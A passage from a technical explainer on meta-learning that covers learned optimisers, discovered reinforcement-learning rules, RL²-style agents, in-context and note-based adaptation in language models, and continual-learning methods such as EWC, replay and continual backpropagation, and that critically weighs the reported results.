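where gₜ is the output of a recurrent network with weights ω. The network receives the current gradient and keeps an internal state, so it can take earlier gradients into account. A "task" here is an entire training job, with its own data, architecture and loss function. For the alphabet program, one episode would mean training a new classifier from random weights.

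Andrychowicz and colleagues applied a small recurrent network, with two layers of 20 units, separately to each weight, because a network that took in every gradient of a large model at once would be far too big. The copies share ω, but each has its own internal state. Applying the optimiser to each weight separately lets it train models of different sizes.

To train ω, the outer loop runs the optimiser for a number of steps, an "unroll", and records the loss at each one. It then adjusts ω to reduce

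the average over tasks of Σₜ L(θₜ), for t = 1 to T

In principle, only the final loss L(θ_T) matters. But an objective with only that term would give the earlier steps no training signal of their own, so Andrychowicz and colleagues summed the losses across steps. They also avoided second derivatives by ignoring how ω affects later gradients, much as first-order MAML does.

"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" trained an optimiser on runs of 100 steps, in segments of 20. On small networks that classify MNIST digits, the learned optimiser clearly outperformed standard optimisers such as Adam, each with a tuned learning rate. It stayed ahead when a run lasted 200 steps, when the network had 40 hidden units instead of 20, and when it had two hidden layers instead of one. But it stopped working when the network's sigmoid activation function was replaced with a ReLU, a very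 common alternative. The data had not changed and the model was no larger, but the gradients behaved differently during training. This failure would have been hard to predict from the other tests.

### Why short practice runs mislead

Real training jobs can last many thousands of steps, and unrolling all of them for every outer update takes a lot of compute. Short unrolls take less, but they reward the wrong behaviour. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that meta-training with a horizon of 100 steps, then typical of the field, chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

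For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½a² + 0.0005b², so the best value for both is 0. The weight a starts at 0, but its gradients are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1. The weight b starts at 100, and its gradients are small and exact. With a large learning rate, the noise keeps moving a away from 0, but with a small one, b barely moves.

| Learning rate | Expected loss after 10 steps | Expected loss after 10,000 steps |
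|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| 0.5 | 5.12 | 0.17 |

An outer loop that stops after 10 steps will select 0.01, because noise does harm immediately, while progress on b takes thousands of steps to show. More practice runs of the same length would lead to the same wrong choice.

Over a long unroll, a tiny change in ω can completely change the course of training, so the exact gradient with respect to ω may explode or vanish. Researchers often use evolution strategies instead. They add small random changes to ω, carry out the runs, and move ω towards the changes that gave lower losses. This averages the loss over many nearby values of ω, which smooths out the extreme sensitivity.

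### VeLO and the cost of full-length runs

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained the learned optimiser *VeLO* on complete training runs, using evolution strategies to minimise the loss at the end of each. This took about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip). The tasks covered many kinds of image model, language model and autoencoder. In VeLO, a recurrent network tracks each block of weights in the model being trained and generates the parameters of a tiny network, with only four units per hidden layer, that updates the individual weights.

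Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 fairly small tasks, similar to those in meta-training but more conventional. With no tuning, VeLO reached the same loss in fewer training steps than Adam on all 83, even though Adam used the best of 15 learning rates for each task. VeLO needed less than a quarter as many steps as Adam on about half of the tasks, and less than a sixteenth as many on 14%.

VeLO had problems further from its training distribution. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO did not generalise to models above 600 million parameters. In the paper's tests on Atari games, agents trained with VeLO stalled at much lower scores than agents trained with a tuned AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam.

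VeLO's meta-training counted only the final loss, so the loss may plateau or even rise partway through a run. A tester who stops early could conclude that the optimiser has failed when it is on course for a good result.

### Learned optimisers in 2025 and 2026

Later work needed far less compute for meta-training. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) used 24 GPU-hours to meta-train an optimiser that outperformed tuned conventional ones on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. Its successor, Celo2, needed 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training on four image-classification tasks with 8 × 8-pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps.

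Celo2 learns less than VeLO, which seems to be a large part of why it generalises. It learns only the update and leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user, as ordinary optimisers do. It also rescales every update to a standard size, so unusual gradients cannot cause an enormous step. For weight matrices it uses a processing step from Muon, a strong hand-designed optimiser, and for some other weights it uses AdamW instead of the learned update.

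On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, Celo2 remained stable over 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of the longest run in its meta-training. It reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also outperformed tuned AdamW in training a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a task about a million times larger than any in its meta-training. But Celo2's learning rate had to be tuned, as AdamW's did, so it lacks VeLO's main convenience of working without that tuning.

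Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) address the horizon problem in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. They point out that every unroll normally begins from random weights, so the optimiser is trained on the early steps in every run but gets little training on the late ones. Their method, ELO, saves the state at which a practice run reached its lowest loss, just before progress stalled or the loss began to climb. Most later runs (80% in their chosen setting) resume from such a state, which directs computing to the stage where learned optimisers tend to fail.

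On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimiser faced hard situations before it could handle easy ones. ELO therefore begins by imitating a hand-designed optimiser and gradually shifts to reducing the task loss directly. The best optimiser to imitate was Muon for Celo2 and AdamW for small_fc, an older and simpler learned optimiser that treats each weight separately.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy, averaged over three runs, for models that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch for 50,000 steps. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

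| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The two small_fc rows are the most informative because they share the same optimiser architecture and the same four tiny practice tasks but use different meta-training methods. The change in method raises accuracy on the transformer from 32% to 75%. An evaluator who found that small_fc failed on long runs could easily have blamed its architecture rather than its meta-training.

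The improvement over AdamW is modest, at 0.3 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 2.4 on ViT-B/16. The learned optimisers overfitted under the settings that suited AdamW and needed stronger data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). In language modelling, Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon on models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and they suspect that four tiny tasks are too few. Meta-training took less than 7 hours on one H100 GPU, so testing this with more tasks should be feasible.

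### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

An optimiser determines how the gradient of a loss is used, but something else has to supply the loss. Choosing that loss is a large part of designing a reinforcement learning method. Researchers designed DQN, a standard method, to train an agent to predict the future reward from each action. They also chose the target for each prediction, which is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next situation.

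In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) meta-trained a network to determine both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. Although the network was meta-trained only on toy environments, the resulting rule could train agents on Atari games to some extent. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled up the approach in a *Nature* paper, producing a rule called DiscoRL.

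One method trains a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Each agent outputs probabilities for its actions and a set of predictions with no meaning assigned in advance. A shared meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent's outputs, and the agent adjusts its weights towards those targets. The outer loop measures how much reward the agents receive and differentiates back through their updates to improve the meta-network. The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. By the end of meta-training, some of the predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's actions would be.

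After this discovery phase, the rule is frozen and used to train new agents from scratch. Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set and discovered Disco103. They also used both rules to train agents in Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not part of either training set. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL outperformed many existing algorithms or was competitive with the best, and it improved with more numerous and varied training environments.

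Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, November 2026) tested it at a much smaller scale. The agents were small networks that read a short list of numbers instead of images, and they trained for 4 million steps, compared with 20 to 200 million for the agents in DiscoRL's own discovery phase. Each score below is an average over five agents, and higher is better.

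| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 was ahead on two of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the differences between individual agents. Four of the tasks are Atari games, which were part of the rule's training, so the rule may not do well even on familiar games when the agent's inputs, network and training time all change. The comparison covers a different regime from the *Nature* results and doesn't contradict them, but a user with small networks and a small budget can't assume those results will carry over.

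Gaspard's main experiment was to discover a rule of the same kind without human-designed games. The sixteen practice environments were random neural networks that determined what happened after each action and how much reward it earned. The resulting rule did worse than DQN on all six tasks in the table, but it beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the study. Comparing the trained and untrained versions isolates what meta-training added, like the with-and-without comparison that Dey and colleagues recommend.

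Test length also affected the results on Acrobot, where an agent has to build up momentum before it can reach its goal. Agents using Gaspard's rule averaged −499 after 500,000 steps, which is almost complete failure. By 4 million steps, four of the five had learned to reach the goal, and the average had risen to −227.

### Tasks in advance, a known horizon and a reset

All these methods need a supply of related tasks before the test begins. Few-shot image classification tasks are easy to make by regrouping the classes in a large dataset. For learned optimisers, each task is a whole training job. Metz and colleagues note that no standard collection of such tasks exists, so they had to write a program that generated them by combining model types, datasets and loss functions. It is hard to specify in advance how related the tasks must be. Celo2 was trained on tiny pictures and still worked on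 language models, while the 2016 optimiser failed with a new activation function.

Most of the methods also depend on knowing roughly how long learning will last. In the example with one weight, MAML's best start is θ = 2 if the learner will take one step on each task, but about 0.15 if it will take two, because two steps almost solve the steep task from anywhere nearby. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), VeLO's user must enter the total number of training steps when training begins, and VeLO uses it to track what fraction of the run remains. Celo2 needs no such input, but in its tests the learning rate was scheduled to fall towards the end of the run, so whoever set the schedule had to know when the run would end.

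Finally, these methods rely on a reset between tasks. A learned optimiser trains a new model for each task and DiscoRL's rule trains a new agent, so, as with MAML, the outer loop never measures how well weights trained on one task work on another. An open-ended stream of tasks may have no reset, and no total number of steps for the user to enter.

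## How systems adapt with frozen weights, from context and stored notes

In memory-based meta-learning, the weights change only during meta-training, whereas MAML and learned optimisers change a model's weights to handle each new task. The outer loop trains a recurrent network or a transformer across many tasks. The trained network then adapts to a new task through its activations, the temporary values it computes from its inputs so far. Here ω is the network's weights and θ is the content of its memory, so a reset means clearing the memory.

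Language models also adapt to their input while their weights stay fixed, and agents built on them often keep written notes from one task to the next. Researchers disagree about whether these notes can replace weight updates.

### RL² and learning across attempts

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network to act as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent gets several attempts at each task, and training works as follows:

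1. The outer loop draws a task, such as a maze with its own layout and target, and clears the network's memory.
2. At every step, the network receives its current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed and a flag showing whether the attempt has ended. It updates its memory and chooses an action.
3. When an attempt ends, the agent returns to the start of the same maze but keeps its memory.
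4. After the last attempt, a standard reinforcement learning method adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts. The next task then begins with an empty memory.

Because the total reward covers all attempts, exploring can increase it. Suppose each task has a safe button that always gives a reward of 0.4 and four unknown buttons, one of which gives 1 and the others 0. An agent with a single attempt should press the safe button, since an unknown one gives only 0.25 on average. An agent with four attempts and a memory should try unknown buttons until it finds the good one, then keep pressing it. Its average reward on successive attempts is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for a total of 2.5, compared with 1.6 from the safe button. A tester who scored only the first attempt would rank the better learner lower. On the next task, the average first-attempt reward drops back to 0.25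 because the good button has moved.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines whose arms pay out with different unknown probabilities. They compared it with the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed strategy, which they gave the true distribution of tasks. The table shows the average total reward.

| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
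| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did worse than the Gittins strategy on the longest and largest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it then performed equally well. The network could therefore run a better algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

In the maze experiment, the agent trained on 1,000 small mazes with two attempts at each. On 1,000 new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. Duan and colleagues then allowed up to five attempts, and the average rose slightly, to between 42.6 and 43.9 steps on the last three. The agent kept most of its improvement but got no better after the second attempt. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched for it again. These figures come from the best training run,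 and results varied greatly between runs.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the same idea on a much larger scale, as it described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, learns in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The task can hide some of its rules, so the agent has to experiment. Attempts last 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA trained with one to six attempts per task. It kept its memory between attempts and lost it between tasks. (DeepMind calls an attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", while Duan and colleagues use the two words the other way round.)

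Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so the team used an automatic curriculum. One version compares the agent with a policy that does nothing and keeps a task only if the two scores suggest that the agent can learn from it. The other, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward it could have got. A new task enters the archive if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive. The estimate uses only the last attempt, which favours tasks that remain difficult after the agent has had time to adapt. Both versions produced much better agents than uniform sampling, and prioritised level replay did best, especially when the agent had many attempts. The tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method selected for complexity.

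The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the training distribution. On over 80% of the tasks, its score on the last attempt rose when it was given more attempts, and it was still improving at 13 attempts, more than twice the number used in training. When given only one attempt, it just matched an agent trained on single attempts, so a test with one attempt per task would not have shown the benefit of training across several.

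On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and human players improved at similar rates with more attempts, though lag may have lowered the human scores. AdA failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA adapted quickly, but its adaptation still depended on what the training tasks had in common with the test.

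A plain recurrent network adapted poorly in XLand. Adding attention, which lets a network look up specific earlier moments, recovered most of the transformer's performance. Expanding the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised test scores, and the larger of two models gained more.

### In-context learning in language models

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Its developers may never have trained it on episodes, but ordinary pretraining has a similar structure. Suppose a web page lists English words with their French translations. A model that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the later lines better, so pretraining rewards learning from context. The early lines serve as the support set, the later lines as the query set, and the weight updates across billions of documents as the outer loop.

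In this sense, in-context learning is meta-learning that nobody set as a training objective. The pretraining loss weights every word equally, and a model can lower it by memorising facts and grammar as well as by learning from context. Hospedales and colleagues' definition of meta-learning requires an explicit outer objective, which excludes ordinary pretraining, though Schaul and Schmidhuber's may include it.

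Researchers also dispute whether the model learns anything from the prompt. A model trained on a lot of French text can already translate it, so translation examples in the prompt may only determine which of its abilities it uses. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed mechanisms, including implicit Bayesian inference, attention circuits called induction heads, and learning algorithms that run in the transformer's activations.

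These explanations can overlap. Meta-training brought the recurrent network that learned to predict insect lengths close to exact Bayesian inference, so evidence of Bayesian inference does not count against meta-learning. Stronger evidence would come from tasks the model could not have learned in pretraining, such as translating into a language with invented words. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) argue in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that without precise definitions and measures, it is still hard to tell how far large models' emergent abilities are genuine meta-learning.

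### ORBIT

A model must explore to learn by trial and error, unlike when it learns from examples in a prompt. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* that even frontier language models struggle to learn from their own trial and error in context. Their method, ORBIT, trains a pretrained language model to do this using the RL² approach. The model gets three attempts at each game, with the full record of earlier attempts in its context, and its reward is the number of attempts that succeed.

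ORBIT trains a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Lin and colleagues tested the model on two games it had not trained on, Maze and Mastermind, with 256 instances of each. In Maze, the model sees only its immediate surroundings. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per attempt to find a hidden sequence. The comparison model trained on the same five games with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded single attempts. The table shows success on the third attempt for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

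| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The Mastermind result is better evidence than the Maze result that training across attempts matters, because training on single attempts lowered the Mastermind score. In Maze, single-attempt training accounts for 23 of the 33 points that ORBIT gained. It also produced most of the extra exploration. After failing once, the original model visited 1.64 new positions on average in its next attempt, compared with 4.11 after single-attempt training and 4.69 after ORBIT. Mastermind is also partly familiar, since Wordle involves finding a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses too.

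Lin and colleagues also trained models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did better mainly on the later attempts, and the largest sometimes did worse on the first, as might happen if it explored early. Averaged over the two games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For these comparisons, they reported the checkpoint that did best on the third attempt at the test games, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

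### Connect the Dots

ORBIT repeats one task, whereas a deployed agent usually faces different tasks in the same surroundings. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) train models for that situation. After each task, the model writes or revises a hint, a short text about its environment that is included in the prompt for the next task. Training covers both solving tasks and writing hints.

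A good hint improves only later scores, so the training method credits each hint with the rewards from the tasks that follow it, and each task attempt with the average reward from that task and the ones after it. ORBIT instead uses a single total reward for the whole series. When Chen and colleagues tried a single total in early experiments, the model did not learn effectively.

The simplest environment, FrozenLake-Obscure, is a grid with holes in which the buttons A, B, C and D each move the agent in a different direction. Which button moves the agent in which direction changes from one environment to the next, and the agent has to discover it. If holes surround the start on three sides, an agent without this information falls in on its first move 75% of the time. A useful hint records what each button does.

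Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of four tasks. Success on the first task, where the model has no hint, rose from 18% to 45%, and success on the fourth rose from 28% to 76%. The gap between them grew from 10 percentage points to 31. If the tasks at both positions are equally hard, the wider gap reflects improvement in writing and using hints, while the rise on the first task reflects better play in general. These are training scores, but the same pattern appeared on larger maps and in sequences of eight tasks.

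The model trained on FrozenLake-Obscure also improved on simulated computer-terminal tasks, but it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones. An average over the whole sequence would not have shown this. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of progress from task to task to the tasks being largely unrelated.

Another experiment used Qwen3.6-27B and three harder domains: inferring an equation from data, controlling a noisy system and finding low-penalty routes across a grid with hidden penalties. After training, the model clearly outperformed the newer Qwen3.8-27B and roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max. But it had practised in these domains, and Chen and colleagues ran the other models with reasoning off or low. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher on the first grid task than on later ones. Its own hints and the partly revealed map appear to have lowered its later scores, so carried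 state can produce a negative gain.

### Can a frozen model be a lifelong learner?

ORBIT starts each new game with an empty context, and Connect the Dots starts each new environment without a hint. Both therefore fit the pattern of meta-learning with resets, although the resets in Connect the Dots are further apart. An agent that keeps its notes indefinitely has no reset. Whether it counts as a lifelong learner depends partly on the definition, but in practice what matters is whether it can use its notes to retain and build on what it learns over a long and changing sequence of tasks.

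One advantage of learning in context is speed. Gou and colleagues had a model repeatedly attempt 749 software-engineering tasks. On a single try, it solved 5.3% of the tasks without any record of these attempts and 76.4% with the record in its context. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same records raised the score only to 8.0%. However, the records could include a successful solution to the very task being tested.

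Notes are also easier to manage than weights. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) points out that items stored separately interfere little with one another and that an agent can delete one without damaging the rest. In a neural network, many items share the same weights, so removing one may harm others.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue against relying on context alone. Long contexts take more computation to process, and models reason less well over them. As stored records accumulate, the system must either use more space or discard details that may matter later. Raw records also generalise poorly to related situations, and a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its data. Weight updates can address these problems by building new skills into the model, but they need careful tuning and can cause forgetting.

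### Prompts, weights and compression under one protocol

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches experimentally. Most of its tests start from Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off and present several stages in a fixed order. Each method updates the system after a stage, and the researchers then score the system on every stage. They tested eight methods:

- **Prompts:** GEPA rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of notes. Both leave the weights alone.
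- **Supervised training:** SFT is ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT also pulls the model towards the outputs of its own previous version, to limit unwanted change.
- **Reinforcement learning:** GRPO reinforces answers that score better than others in the same group. SDPO trains the model to prefer its own higher-scoring answers.
- **Compression:** Cartridges condenses text into a trained block of internal memory that the model loads before answering. In-place TTT makes temporary changes to some weights as it processes each input.

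The best method depended on what was changing.

| What changes | Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT alone finished at or above its starting score in all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance and lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 (cleaned version) | GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of new facts, up from 0.17 | SFT and SDFT learned almost none of the new facts |
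| A slow trend | Predicting from company reports whether shares will rise, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT reached about 62% on future years; Cartridges stayed at 55–58% | GEPA, ACE and GRPO lost accuracy on future years |
| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions | Chains of linked tasks in Gmail | ACE raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%; SFT raised a smaller model from 0% to 40.0% | Every method was close to failure on ten-step chains |

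In the domain test, each domain has its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. GEPA's finance score may therefore have fallen partly because its prompt now specifies the biology format. Since GEPA never changes the weights, restoring the finance prompt should restore the finance score. Catastrophic forgetting in weights can be reversed this simply only if someone saved the old weights.

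The Wikipedia test shows how much the data can affect a conclusion. In the original version, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which the researchers took as evidence that the method corrupts existing knowledge. But many of the supposed changes were only differences in formatting. The decline disappeared after the researchers removed these and gave partial credit. GRPO still learned some new facts without harming the old ones, but the improvement of 0.05 amounts to two or three answers out of 50.

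The share-price result is also weak. After the model has trained on 2019, the only future year left to test is 2020, which has 50 test reports. A score of 62% means 31 correct predictions, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Always predicting a rise could also beat 50% in a year when most shares rose.

In the Gmail experiment, changing the prompt with ACE and changing the weights with SFT both helped, but the results don't show which is better because the setups differed. ACE used a 32-billion-parameter model and learned from that model's own attempts, without a held-out set of chains. SFT trained an 8-billion-parameter model on successful runs by larger models.

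The study has two further weaknesses as evidence in this dispute. The compression methods could train again on data from every earlier stage, while the other methods received only the current stage, so Cartridges' stability is weak evidence that it retains what it learned. The prompt methods also relied on a model with no special training in using notes, a skill that Connect the Dots substantially improved in the same base model. The abstract of *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that different patterns of change need different kinds of update. The paper's results support that conclusion better than they support any general ranking of notes and weights.

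### Moving experience from notes into weights

Dorovatas and colleagues propose combining stored memory with occasional weight updates. Their design has a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory that lasts beyond it. New experience goes into long-term memory, where the agent can use it immediately. Occasionally, when the agent is idle, it replays this material and trains the core model on the parts that seem generally useful. Updating the weights rarely should reduce forgetting, and moving material into them should keep the long-term memory from growing without limit. They propose this as a direction for research and did not build or test the system.

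Gou and colleagues tested a way to move experience from context into weights. A copy of the model with the record of earlier attempts in its context acted as the teacher. At each recorded step, the teacher chose what to do next, and the student model learned to make the same choice without seeing the full record. This training required no further interaction with the environment. On 749 software tasks, the student solved 51.4% without the record, keeping 64.8% of the improvement the record had provided.

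Most of that improvement was specific to the practised tasks. On 494 new software tasks, success rose from 4.6% to 8.8%. In a separate experiment with six text-adventure games, five rounds of collecting experience and training on it raised the average score from 7.1 to 47.0, even though the agent discarded its records after each round. The same games returned every round, so the experiment showed that gains could accumulate but did not test whether the agent could stay good at old games while learning new ones.

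*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines written instructions, or skills, with weight updates in a working agent. When the agent fails, a language model writes new skills for it, which take effect immediately. Weight training happens later, while the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting. It uses only attempts made after the latest skills took effect, so that the model does not train on mistakes those skills have already corrected. Because this training rewards performance after the skills have adapted, MetaClaw has an outer objective as well as lasting state.

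On a benchmark of 44 simulated workdays, the full system raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4% to 40.6%. New instructions alone raised accuracy by at most 32% in relative terms, or about 7 points from 21.4%, so most of the increase seems to have required weight updates. In the 30-day part of the benchmark, tasks get harder each day, so an agent could be learning even if its daily score stays flat. Testing a copy with the original weights and none of the new instructions on the same day's tasks would show whether the agent had learned.

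## How systems learn a long sequence of tasks, and how meta-training can help

An agent that keeps updating its weights through a long sequence of tasks, as MetaClaw does, risks both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. Engineers treat the two with different methods. Ordinary meta-training doesn't expose a system to either problem, so some researchers have put whole sequences of tasks inside the inner loop.

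### Protecting important weights

Lack of capacity is rarely why a network forgets one task after learning another. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) point out in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* that the same network can usually learn both tasks well if it trains on them together. So weights that suit both tasks exist, but training on the second task alone optimizes only for that task.

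Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for them by making some weights harder to change than others. After the alphabet program learns Georgian, EWC stores its weights θ* and an importance Fᵢ for each weight. The program then learns Armenian by minimising

L(θ, Armenian) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in weight i would alter the program's predictions on Georgian.

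For example, suppose the program has two weights, a and b, and its Georgian loss is 50(a − 1)² + 0.5(b − 1)². Both weights equal 1 after it learns Georgian. Moving a away from 1 raises this loss 100 times as much as moving b the same distance, so their importances are 100 and 1. The Armenian loss is 5(a + b − 4)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 4.

| Training on Armenian | a | b | Georgian loss | Armenian loss |
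|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2 | 2 | 50.5 | 0 |
| EWC with λ = 1 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

Plain gradient descent moves both weights equally. EWC makes almost the whole change in b, where it does little harm to Georgian.

Here the penalty happens to equal the Georgian loss exactly, so EWC finds the same weights as joint training. In a real network the penalty only approximates the old task's loss near θ*, and it treats each weight separately even though their effects interact. Each new task also adds its own penalty, which leaves the network less free to learn.

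### Replaying old examples

Replay stores some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. Some methods avoid storing the originals by training a second network to generate imitations of them.

Javed and White (2019) compared EWC and replay in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*. They pretrained networks on 963 Omniglot characters, then trained them on new characters in sequence, using 15 images of each. The table shows accuracy at the end of the sequence on other images of all the new characters.

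| Method | 50 characters, one per task | 100 characters, five per task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| EWC | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Replay, with 200 stored images | 52.6% | 24.3% |
| Same images in shuffled order | 54.0% | 48.0% |

EWC barely helped. Replay came close to shuffled training on the shorter sequence, where the buffer could hold more than a quarter of the 750 training images. On the longer sequence, the buffer could hold about an eighth of the training images, and accuracy was half that of shuffled training. A replay result therefore means little unless the buffer size and sequence length are reported with it.

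Engineers still use replay with large language models. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe by Ibrahim and colleagues for continuing to pretrain a model on new text. The recipe raises the learning rate again and mixes in a little of the original text. Models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned the new text with almost no drop in performance on the old. Models also tend to forget less when they learn from their own current outputs, as in much reinforcement learning, than when they learn from answers collected beforehand.

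Hou and colleagues also discuss "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps its knowledge but no longer applies it properly to an earlier task. Zheng and colleagues found that this accounted for part of the decline in language models' scores on earlier tasks. That part was recoverable, and freezing the models' bottom layers largely prevented it. A test that gives a model no chance to recover will count both spurious forgetting and actual loss of knowledge as forgetting.

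### Networks that stop learning

Dohare and colleagues studied loss of plasticity in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), work they later published in *Nature* (2024). They trained a network on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, each of which was to tell two classes of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. Forgetting could not have caused this fall, because each score covered only the current task.

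Standard training begins with random weights, which give the network a variety of units to build on. As training continues, that variety declines. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring it:

1. It estimates how useful each hidden unit is from the unit's activity and the size of its outgoing weights.
2. It regularly gives a small fraction of the least useful units new random incoming weights.
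3. It sets the outgoing weights of these units to zero, so that the network's predictions do not suddenly change, and protects the units from replacement until they have had time to learn.

This maintained plasticity throughout the experiments. Penalising large weights, a much older technique, also helped considerably. But continual backpropagation has no mechanism for protecting old tasks, and a unit that contributes little to Armenian may be needed for Georgian.

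Researchers later looked for networks that do not need such repairs. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. These networks can represent only linear functions, so the paper proposes passing each unit's input through both a sine and a cosine. Wherever one curve is flat, the other is close to a straight line, so the network keeps some of the trainability of a linear one.

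Researchers have not settled on a single cause of plasticity loss. The literature behind *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) includes explanations based on dormant units, changes in the curvature of the loss, and churn, in which training on some inputs changes the outputs for others.

### Why short episodes do not help

Meta-training on short, separate episodes does not train a system to avoid either problem. As the example with one weight showed, forgetting incurs no penalty because the system is reset after each task. Son and colleagues add that MAML lets every weight change, which may make a network too plastic to retain much.

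The same applies to plasticity. If every episode starts from the same weights and lasts five steps, meta-training never includes a network that has lost plasticity after learning 2,000 tasks.

Meta-training on tasks in sequence is not enough to prevent forgetting if the outer loop does not test retention. Irie and colleagues meta-trained a network that learns from labelled images as it processes them. It received 75 images for one five-class task and then 75 for another, and the outer loop rewarded accuracy on each task immediately after its images. At meta-test, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20%, which is chance level, once the network had learned the second. The forgetting appeared during meta-training as the network became better at learning. Irie and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that does not preserve old tasks is easier to find than one that does.

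### A fixed encoder with a fast-changing top

Javed and White's method, online-aware meta-learning (OML), divides a network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a few top layers, which turn the features into a prediction. Meta-training works as follows:

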